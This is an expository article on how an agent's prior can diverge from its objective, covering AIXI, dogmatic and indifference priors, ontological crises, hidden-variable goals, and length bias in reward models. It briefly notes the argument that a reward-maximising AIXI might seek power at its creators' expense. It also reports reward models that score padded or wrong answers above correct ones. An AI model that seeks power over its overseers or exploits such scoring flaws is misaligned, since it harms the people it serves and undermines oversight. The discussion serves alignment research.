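# Mismatch between what an agent's prior ranks and what its objective values

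## What a prior ranks, what an objective values, and how they differ

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a program that drives a car. An agent without full information about its surroundings starts with a prior, the weights it gives to possible accounts of the world before it has any evidence. It judges outcomes by its objective.

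The prior and the objective often concern different variables. A prior may favour accounts of the world with short descriptions, while the objective concerns people's welfare. The length of a description carries no information about welfare, so an agent can favour an account, and act on it, for reasons unrelated to its goal. This is often harmless, but researchers disagree about when it causes harm and whether more evidence, better models or a different prior would help.

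### Beliefs and expected utility

A hypothesis is one candidate account of what produces the agent's observations. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the evidence that actually turns up, and that probability is its likelihood. To update, the agent multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$:

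$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

With two hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1 and a reading is twice as probable under the less favoured hypothesis. The odds fall to 2 to 1. A reading equally probable under both would have left them at 4 to 1, as would a million such readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of the updating rule. The rule does not fix the weights an agent starts with, and Bayesians disagree about those. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add requirements, typically that an agent spread its weight evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

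The objective enters through expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an act, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability that the act leads to each outcome. Written out over hypotheses:

$$EU(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid D) \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o)$$

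This formula requires every hypothesis with nonzero weight to supply outcomes that $U$ can evaluate, because $U$ takes outcomes $o$ as input.

Those outcomes need not be observable. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that the agent infers and never observes directly, and most human concerns are of this sort. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a homely example: dogs out of sight in the kitchen, whose happiness their owner cares about and can judge only from a mental model. Hibbard's proposal for artificial agents is to learn a model $m$ of the environment first and then compute utility on the model's hidden states $z$, averaging over the agent's uncertainty about them:

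$$u(D) = \sum_z P(z \mid D, m)\, u_m(D, z)$$

### Three standard cases

The clearest case is AIXI, an idealised agent described in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) that no computer can run exactly. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate its perceptions. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. It is the best-known simplicity prior, meaning a prior that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. AIXI drops each program whose output contradicts the history so far, averages total future reward over the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest average. The prior depends only on program length, while the reward is a number that arrives with each observation. Two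 programs can differ by a single bit and yield very different rewards for the same action.

Practical systems usually learn their hypotheses from data. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls one design, the recurrent state-space model, the workhorse of the field. It carries a memory of the past, $h_t$, and a latent state, $z_t$. Before the camera image $o_t$ arrives, one network computes a distribution over the latent state from memory alone, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, which engineers call the prior. After the image arrives, another network computes the posterior, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$. The model computes a new prior at every time step, but it plays the same role. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained such a model on driving in the CARLA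 simulator. Its basic training rewarded it for reproducing the camera image and four numbers about the car (speed, steering, heading error and distance from the lane centre), and for keeping the prior and posterior close together. Obstacles affected this training only as pixels in the image, although the planner's task included not hitting them.

In the remaining case the agent learns the objective itself. A reward model is a model that developers train on human or machine judgements so that it can score outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. The usual formula, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets it out, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

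$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the question paired with each answer, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training pushes the scores to reproduce the judgements, however the network computes them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in developers' datasets, so length alone helps to predict the judgement. Length is a surface feature, meaning a property that is easy to read and correlates with quality but is not part of it. The word "prior" fits only loosely here, since nobody writes down weights over scoring functions. But some functions are easier for a network to learn than others, and when several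 fit the judgements about equally well, the tendency to learn the easier ones acts as a prior.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The mismatch is most radical when the goal's variables have no counterpart in the agent's beliefs. An ontology is the set of variables and objects in which a model describes the world, and an agent may replace its ontology as it learns. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function is defined only on states of the old ontology, so it cannot compute expected utility from its new beliefs. To keep its goal, the agent needs a function $\phi$ that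 maps each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The old utility function can then evaluate the result.

Sometimes an objective refers to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could serve human values, raises the question of how to help a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Hibbard points out that a designer has to specify the goal variable before the agent has learned its model, so the learned model may contain no variable that fits the specification, or several. AIXI avoids this problem because its reward is part of what it perceives, and every program in its prior outputs a reward. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for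 those changes.

A goal can also translate perfectly well and still depend on something that no evidence can settle. Statisticians call a variable identified if enough data would settle its value, whatever the prior. In another example from *The Pointers Problem*, someone may hope that a person who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The hope makes sense in every hypothesis about what happened, but hypotheses that disagree about whether the person is happy can predict the same observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a general version of this situation, in which two agents give the same probability to everything they might observe but explain it with different latent variables. The likelihood ratio between two such models is always 1, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. For some goals, one can therefore prove that no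 amount of data will help.

Neglect occurs when the goal variable has a translation and the data would determine it, but the agent's weights or limited capacity leave it out, as in the driving study. Kwon and colleagues attached a probe, a small classifier that reads the latent state and estimates whether an obstacle is ahead. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random scene with an obstacle gets a higher reading than a random clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. On states the model computed from real camera images, the AUC was 0.85. When the model predicted future states without new images, as planning requires, the AUC fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after fifteen. The car avoided all 28 obstacles it met when it had their true coordinates, but avoided none without those coordinates and the special steering aids that relied on them.

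In a further test, Kwon and colleagues changed the planner's preferences so that latent states with obstacles scored clearly worse than those without, and the car still did not avoid them. This makes the mismatch one of belief and not simply a badly written goal. The planner's uncertainty signal, the disagreement among five prediction networks, gave no warning either, because it separated obstacle scenes from clear ones no better than chance. This is a case study of one trained model on three fixed routes. Some of the measured fading may also be an artefact, because the researchers trained the probe on states computed from real images and then applied it to imagined ones. They reply that a fixed difference between the two kinds of state would cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the signal kept fading through all fifteen.

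More data, or more capacity to use it, can correct neglect, but neither can supply a missing translation or distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same data.

### Noise and systematic distortion

None of these mismatches has to push an agent's choices in a particular direction. A systematic distortion is an error that keeps its direction as data or optimisation increases. It is like a kitchen scale that always reads five grams heavy, where averaging many weighings removes the random errors but leaves the extra five grams. Suppose a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Random scoring errors make the choice less reliable, but they do not make the chosen answers consistently longer. A scoring bonus for length does, and its effect is larger with a thousand answers than with a hundred.

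*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them at or near the state of the art, for systematic errors. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded. All five models failed this test. An older model was at chance between correct and incorrect answers of ordinary length, yet it usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, penalized padding so much that a concise wrong answer could outscore a padded correct one. A developer normally trains against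 one reward model, whose errors all push the same way, although the errors of all five might look random when pooled.

### The hidden tank

In a simple example where a mismatch decides an action, an agent must choose whether to fill a tank that nobody can see into. It has two hypotheses, both programs, that predict the same sensor readings whatever it does. The tank is full in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and empty in the second, which is 12 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The simplicity prior gives them weights of $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, or odds of 4 to 1, so P(empty) = 1/5. Filling the tank lowers the objective's value by 1 whatever the tank's state. Leaving an empty tank unfilled lowers it by 3, and this loss falls on people whom the sensors do not cover. If the loss reached the agent as a reward signal, the signal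 would reveal the state of the tank.

| Action | Loss if full | Loss if empty | Expected loss at P(empty) = 1/5 | Expected loss at P(empty) = 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

At P(empty) = 1/5, leaving the tank alone has a lower expected loss than filling it, 0.6 against 1, and since no reading shifts the odds, the agent never fills it. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is always relative to some way of describing things. In a programming language that reverses the lengths of the same two hypotheses, P(empty) becomes 4/5 and the expected loss from leaving the tank rises to 2.4, so the agent fills it every time, even though the observations, the loss from each outcome and the goal are the same.

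Neither agent has reasoned badly. If four in five such tanks were full, never filling would be the best policy. But the 4 to 1 odds came from the lengths of two programs, not from a count of tanks. If the tank is empty, the first agent loses 3 instead of 1 every round for as long as it runs. If the tank is full, the second agent wastes 1 every round. Either way, the error is systematic and experience does not reduce it.

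A small difference in length can tip the decision. The two actions break even at P(empty) = 1/3, which is odds of 2 to 1 against empty, or a difference of one bit. A little evidence can also remove the problem. Suppose each agent can read a gauge that is right nine times in ten. If the gauge shows empty, the agent that began at 1/5 moves to about 0.69 and fills the tank. If it shows full, the agent that began at 4/5 moves to about 0.31, just under the break-even point, and leaves the tank alone. After one reading, both agents follow the gauge, and the choice of language no longer affects what they do.

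Five views of the mismatch differ on how often real goals resemble the tank without a gauge. Defenders of universal induction expect evidence to correct the prior, with a limit on total prediction error set by the initial weights. Others answer that much of what people care about depends on things evidence cannot settle, so the prior continues to determine the agent's choices. Wentworth and Lorell, among others, hope that models that predict the same world well will arrive at shared variables, which would allow a goal to be transferred from one model to another. Many engineers would rather fit the model to the goal from the start and use its limited capacity for whatever changes decisions. Some theorists doubt that beliefs and goals can be separated so cleanly, and regard a prior as partly a measure of how much an agent cares about each way the world might be.

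## The view that evidence will correct the prior

The case for specifying beliefs and goals separately goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he set out axioms for consistent choices among gambles and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility. The person's choices determine a single set of probabilities. They also determine the utilities, except for an arbitrary zero point and unit, so adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. It is mainly two of the axioms that allow a person to change their mind about the weather without changing what they want. The first requires that their ranking of prizes not depend on which state of the world turns out to be actual. The second requires that if they would rather bet on rain than on snow, they keep that preference whatever the prize.

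Defenders of universal induction think a prior that ignores the objective is harmless as long as the agent's predictions become accurate. Accurate predictions are useful for any objective, whether it concerns reward, welfare or the level of liquid in a tank.

### AIXI

In Hutter's AIXI, the agent that averages over all programs, beliefs and goals enter the calculation separately. Time runs in cycles up to $m$, the end of the agent's life. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Write $e_t$ for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ together, and $e_{1:m}$ for the whole series. The agent's beliefs give each possible history a weight $W$, the sum of the prior weights of all the programs $q$ that would produce it:

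$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language. The goal comes in when the agent chooses its action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\, W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

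The bracket contains the rewards still to come in a given history. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans. It assumes it will take the best action at every later step and averages over what it might observe in between. A designer can give the agent a different goal by changing the bracket and keeping the same weights.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when all computable environments are weighted by the universal prior, although some other agent may do better in any particular environment. The report adds that AIXI needs no separate drive to explore. An action that is likely to reduce an uncertainty that matters raises the reward the agent expects later, so the agent explores for as long as it expects exploring to increase its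 total reward.

### A limit on total error

The main support for the view is a short theorem about prediction. Suppose a predictor pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits whenever something happens to which it had given probability $p$. Certainty that proves right costs nothing, a fair guess between two outcomes costs 1 bit, and confident mistakes are expensive. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis and $w$ its prior weight. The agent predicts with the mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all its hypotheses. For any sequence of observations $x$, the mixture's probability is a sum of positive terms, one of which is $w\,\mu(x)$. Therefore

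$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the left side of the second inequality is the mixture's total loss over the whole sequence. The right side is the loss of a predictor that used the true program from the start, plus a constant. Sterkenburg shows that this holds for every sequence of any length. If the true program is 100 bits long, its weight is $2^{-100}$, and the agent's total loss is never more than 100 bits above that predictor's. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

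*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same limit for the expected total gap between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, so the gap must shrink to zero. For a deterministic world, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the program's length, or 139 for a 100-bit program.

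Evidence can overcome a very unfavourable prior quickly. If the gauge reads the tank correctly nine times in ten and its errors are independent, each correct reading multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by 9 and each wrong one divides them by 9. The average gain is about 2.5 bits per reading, so a true hypothesis that starts with odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against it reaches even odds after about forty readings.

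The result also extends to other objectives. Suppose an agent must repeatedly make a decision that doesn't affect what it observes next, such as whether to carry an umbrella. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* compares an agent that decides using the mixture with one that knows the true probabilities. If the informed agent's total expected loss is finite, the mixture agent's is too. If the informed agent's loss grows without limit, the ratio of the two losses tends to 1. A farmer and a commuter could therefore use the same prior over weather programs, chosen without regard to either's concerns, and each would eventually do about as well as someone who knew the true probabilities.

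### Merging of opinions

Agents that start with different priors can also come to agree. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two agents see the same data, and the first gives some probability to every event the second considers possible, then the second must be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. A universal prior gives weight to every computable hypothesis, so its forecasts merge with the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, even if the programming language used to define the prior was poorly chosen.

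*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents such results as an answer to the complaint that Bayesians may start from any prior they like. Its reason is that agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity. But the agreement is only about observations, so it doesn't cover goals that depend on hidden states, such as the state of the tank.

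No real computer can have the full guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns it and has a log loss of at least 1 bit at every step. The universal prior escapes this argument only because no computer can calculate it. Two computable approximations to it need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable process generates the data.

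### Programs that stop predicting

If beliefs and goals separate cleanly, AIXI should work with any reasonable goal in place of reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to achieve this by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. They do so partly for safety, because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

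They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make as little difference as one likes. Without that condition there may be no best policy. Imagine a button that pays $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it at step $t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. (Continuity also excludes unbounded utilities, which raise problems of their own.)

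Some programs in the prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all in advance. When a program might stop, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations add up to less than one. The agent can treat the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, which is in effect the agent's death. The designer must then specify how good or bad a history that ends there is. Alternatively, the agent can treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter then have it consider every way of distributing that probability over possible continuations and use the one with the lowest expected utility.

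Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the environment ends before paying. The agent values a reward at step $t$ at $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always taking action 1 is worth $\frac12 + \frac14 + \dots = 1$. An agent that always takes action 2 collects the payment at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so that policy is worth

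$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

This calculation treats the end as death, with no reward afterwards, and the safe policy has the higher value. Under the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy therefore guarantees 1 at each step $t$ and adds another 1 with probability $2^{-t}$. Wyeth and Hutter note that its value is higher on this reading. That value is $1 + \frac13 = \frac43$, which makes the risky policy the better choice.

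| How the agent treats missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Rescaling what remains to add up to one | 1 | 2 | Risky |

The third row differs from the second only because the possible rewards now include 0, although this environment never gives that reward. The last row follows Solomonoff's proposal to disregard the missing probability, which eliminates the danger.

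The death reading also breaks Savage's rule that adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. If the designer lowers both rewards by 1, to 0 and 1, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent now takes the risk. Death still counts as zero, so lowering the other rewards makes it relatively more attractive.

Neither reading has a strong justification. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Sterkenburg regards the missing probability as mainly a formal device, and asks why a possibility like the end of the universe should not be something a program can predict. Neither the weights nor the rewards determine how to treat the missing probability, so separating beliefs from goals leaves a gap. The gap is limited, because a designer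 can assign a utility to every history that ends and then use ordinary expected utility.

### Actions the agent never tries

A more serious problem is that the limit on total error applies only to what the agent observes, which depends partly on its own actions. AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes may not improve at all.

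Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

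The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is as universal as the old one. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic. While the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same observations, so their odds stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and set $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The agent is then about 99% sure that any departure leads to permanent zero reward, so the expected value of departing is at most $0.01/1.01$, or just under 0.01. If it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing, even if another action would give a reward of 1 forever.

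This prior does almost no harm to prediction. Since $\xi'$ is at least $\xi/200$, its total loss exceeds that of the ordinary mixture by at most $\log_2 200$, about 7.6 bits. Unlike the tank's contents, the relevant fact is also one the agent could observe, because a single departure would show whether the threat was real. But the agent never departs, so the distortion is systematic, and more data of the kind it collects will not correct it.

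The paper's other construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, so the agent's choices are arbitrary. When the agent has two available actions, the machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and swaps the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes.

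These results undermine claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on a test that uses a suitable machine.

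Hutter had also pointed out in 2012 that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever after the first point at which they act differently.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI may never converge to acting optimally.

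Evidence does correct the prior in some cases. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, whereas a far-sighted one with a dogmatic prior may get only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Bayesian agents that look further and further ahead also come to act optimally across a class of environments where they can see the full state and can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent.

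### Simplicity and language

A preference for short programs does not necessarily exclude dogmatic priors, even though they look contrived, because program length depends on the language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that this preference rules out little until someone fixes a language. For any prior that gives some weight to each of finitely many hypotheses, there is a code in which shorter descriptions get more weight and every weight is within a factor of two of the original.

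A standard method from coding theory can present even a prejudiced prior as a preference for simplicity. It gives a hypothesis with weight $p$ a description of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, rounded up to a whole number. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give descriptions of 1, 3 and 4 bits. A workable code with these lengths exists because $2^{-1} + 2^{-3} + 2^{-4}$ is less than 1. The simplicity prior for that code has weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625, each more than half of the original.

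Sterkenburg raises a related doubt about whether simplicity explains the success of universal prediction. The proof of the bound requires only that the true hypothesis has some weight. Any assignment of positive weights would give a finite bound, with different constants, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. This preference does affect which truths are easy to learn, but which ones again depends on the language.

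Bennett (2023) proposes replacing shortness with weakness, a quantity unrelated to description length, and claims to prove that it gives a hypothesis the best chance of generalising. *The Wrong Razor* develops the idea for agents that act. A policy is weaker if it remains compatible with more of the further commitments the agent might take on. Changing the code does not change a policy's weakness. The proof that the weakest correct policy is best assumes that future requirements are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order does not affect their probability. That is also an assumption about the world, so the proposal still needs a prior, even though it does not depend on language.

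### How defenders reply

The usual defence is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. Any universal machine can run another's programs once it has an interpreter of fixed length, so the probabilities that two universal priors give any sequence differ by at most a fixed factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that algorithmic information theory treats the choice as largely insignificant for this reason and proves theorems that hold for every universal machine.

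This is a good answer for prediction over the long run. It is weaker for a particular sequence because, as Sterkenburg notes, someone who chooses the machines after seeing the sequence can make the difference between them as large as they like. It fails for action, as Leike and Hutter's example shows. A factor of 200 adds 7.6 bits to a predictor's total loss, but the same factor in an expected utility can outweigh any benefit the agent hopes to gain from a new action. In the tank example, a factor of two was enough to reach the point where the decision changes.

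Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes an idealised version of such training. The method starts with a prior over machines and multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gives to each sequence in the training data. The excess loss on the whole dataset is then at most $\log_2(1/w)$, by the earlier argument, where $w$ is the starting weight of the process that generated the data, so the average excess per sequence goes to zero as the dataset grows.

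However, Young proves that this scheme produces the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, and it depends on the prior over machines just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of machine. It is also still a theory of prediction. Records of other agents trying forbidden actions without harm would be evidence against a threat to everyone, but not against a hypothesis that only this agent suffers for departing from its policy.

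More exploration would expose a false threat, but AIXI's built-in exploration cannot do this, because the agent judges whether exploring is worthwhile by the same prior that makes it look disastrous. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that Leike and Hutter discuss, adds exploration for its own sake. In every computable environment, and whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, the average difference over time between what BayesExp achieves and the best it could still achieve tends to zero.

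An agent that falls into an inescapable trap meets this standard once nothing better is available to it. BayesExp must also take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That may be acceptable in a game that the agent can restart. Where some mistakes are permanent, an agent can either trust its prior about untried actions or risk making a permanent mistake by trying them.

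The remaining reply is that sensible designers would choose a natural machine, but nobody has a satisfactory general definition of one. The machine behind the indifference prior does look unnatural, because it has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime and must be changed whenever that lifetime changes. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a general definition by imagining a process that jumps randomly between machines, favoring those that are easier to simulate, and asking where it would spend its time in the long run, but that question has no stable answer.

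Another idea is to require short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference. Even that might not exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter estimate that an ordinary machine needs little more than a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ to imitate the dogmatic one, and these descriptions can be as short as "always do nothing" and "one in a hundred". The interpreter in the other direction takes about 7 bits. People can tell this prior is bad because they know something about the world, namely that inaction is not usually the only safe course. Sterkenburg observes that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the data, and a universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

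## The view that goals depend on things evidence cannot settle

The theorems on universal induction are about predicting observations. Critics accept the theorems but doubt that they help much, because many goals concern things the agent never observes. As the agent's model improves, the concepts its designers used to define the goal may disappear from the model. Even if the concepts survive, the goal may be achieved under one hypothesis but not under another that fits all the evidence equally well.

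### When a new ontology has no place for the goal

De Blanc calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its ontology and finds its goal undefined in the new one, as with the temperature-controlling agent that learned quantum physics. People can go through something similar. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and then no longer sees the point of many personal goals.

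De Blanc's method for finding the translation $\phi$ from new states to old ones applies to models with finitely many hidden states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent also needs a function $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse of $\phi$.

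With a good pair of translations, either model can do the other's work. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each discrepancy by Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, the average extra loss in bits from forecasting with the wrong probabilities. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent looks for the pair that minimises

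$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them by small steps. The best of ten runs gave this result:

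| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The fit is imperfect because four cells cannot be matched one to one with five. In the old model, moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. Translating that move into the new model and back gives a probability of only about 0.62 of reaching cell 3, which adds 0.68 bits to the total.

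This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If it had wanted to stand in old cell 2, the same translation would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about one half. That one half comes from the fitting procedure, and it is hard to say whether it matches what the agent "really" wanted.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large ontologies. The search also found several local optima, so a single run may produce a poor translation. The method requires both models to have the same sensors and actions.

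A further problem arises when two states play the same role in a model. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' labels. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin that no sensor can read and no action can turn, and the agent wants the coin to show heads. The new model also has two states that never change and look the same from outside. Matching the first state to heads gives a total divergence of zero, and so does matching it to tails. The procedure can therefore reverse the goal without any loss of fit.

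A more recent definition makes it clear when no translation exists at all. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function that turns each possible course of events $\xi$ into a list of numbers, one for each feature. If $\lambda$ is a person's ontology and $\hat\lambda$ an AI's, a linear ontology translation is a linear function $\Psi$ such that

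$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi$$

If two courses of events have the same features for the AI but different ones for the person, no such function can exist, linear or otherwise, because it would have to give two outputs for one input. Giving the AI a richer model might fix this, but someone would still have to find $\Psi$.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an AI whose goal is to make diamonds to distinguish two obstacles to writing the translation by hand. Its designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since protons contain quarks and quarks might contain something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes how the second obstacle affects learned systems. To attach a utility function to a system's internal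 states, designers would have to understand those states in advance, and further learning could change the states and mangle the function.

### Agents that keep their first ontology

De Blanc's agent explicitly switches from one ontology to another. If designers write an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent never makes this switch. Evidence only changes the weights of its hypotheses, which all use the original terms. If no hypothesis fits the evidence, the agent becomes increasingly confused. If the prior is rich enough, the agent finds some way to explain its observations in the original terms. In both cases it can still compute utilities, so it doesn't face the ontological crisis that de Blanc describes.

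But the goal may no longer match reality as the designers intended. Suppose the temperature-controlling agent's prior includes every world that obeys classical physics. In some of those worlds, a vast classical computer calculates what quantum physics predicts and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. Such a hypothesis could fit the evidence very well, but its only atoms would be those of the computer and its surroundings. The agent would keep pursuing a well-defined goal about those atoms, which do not exist in reality.

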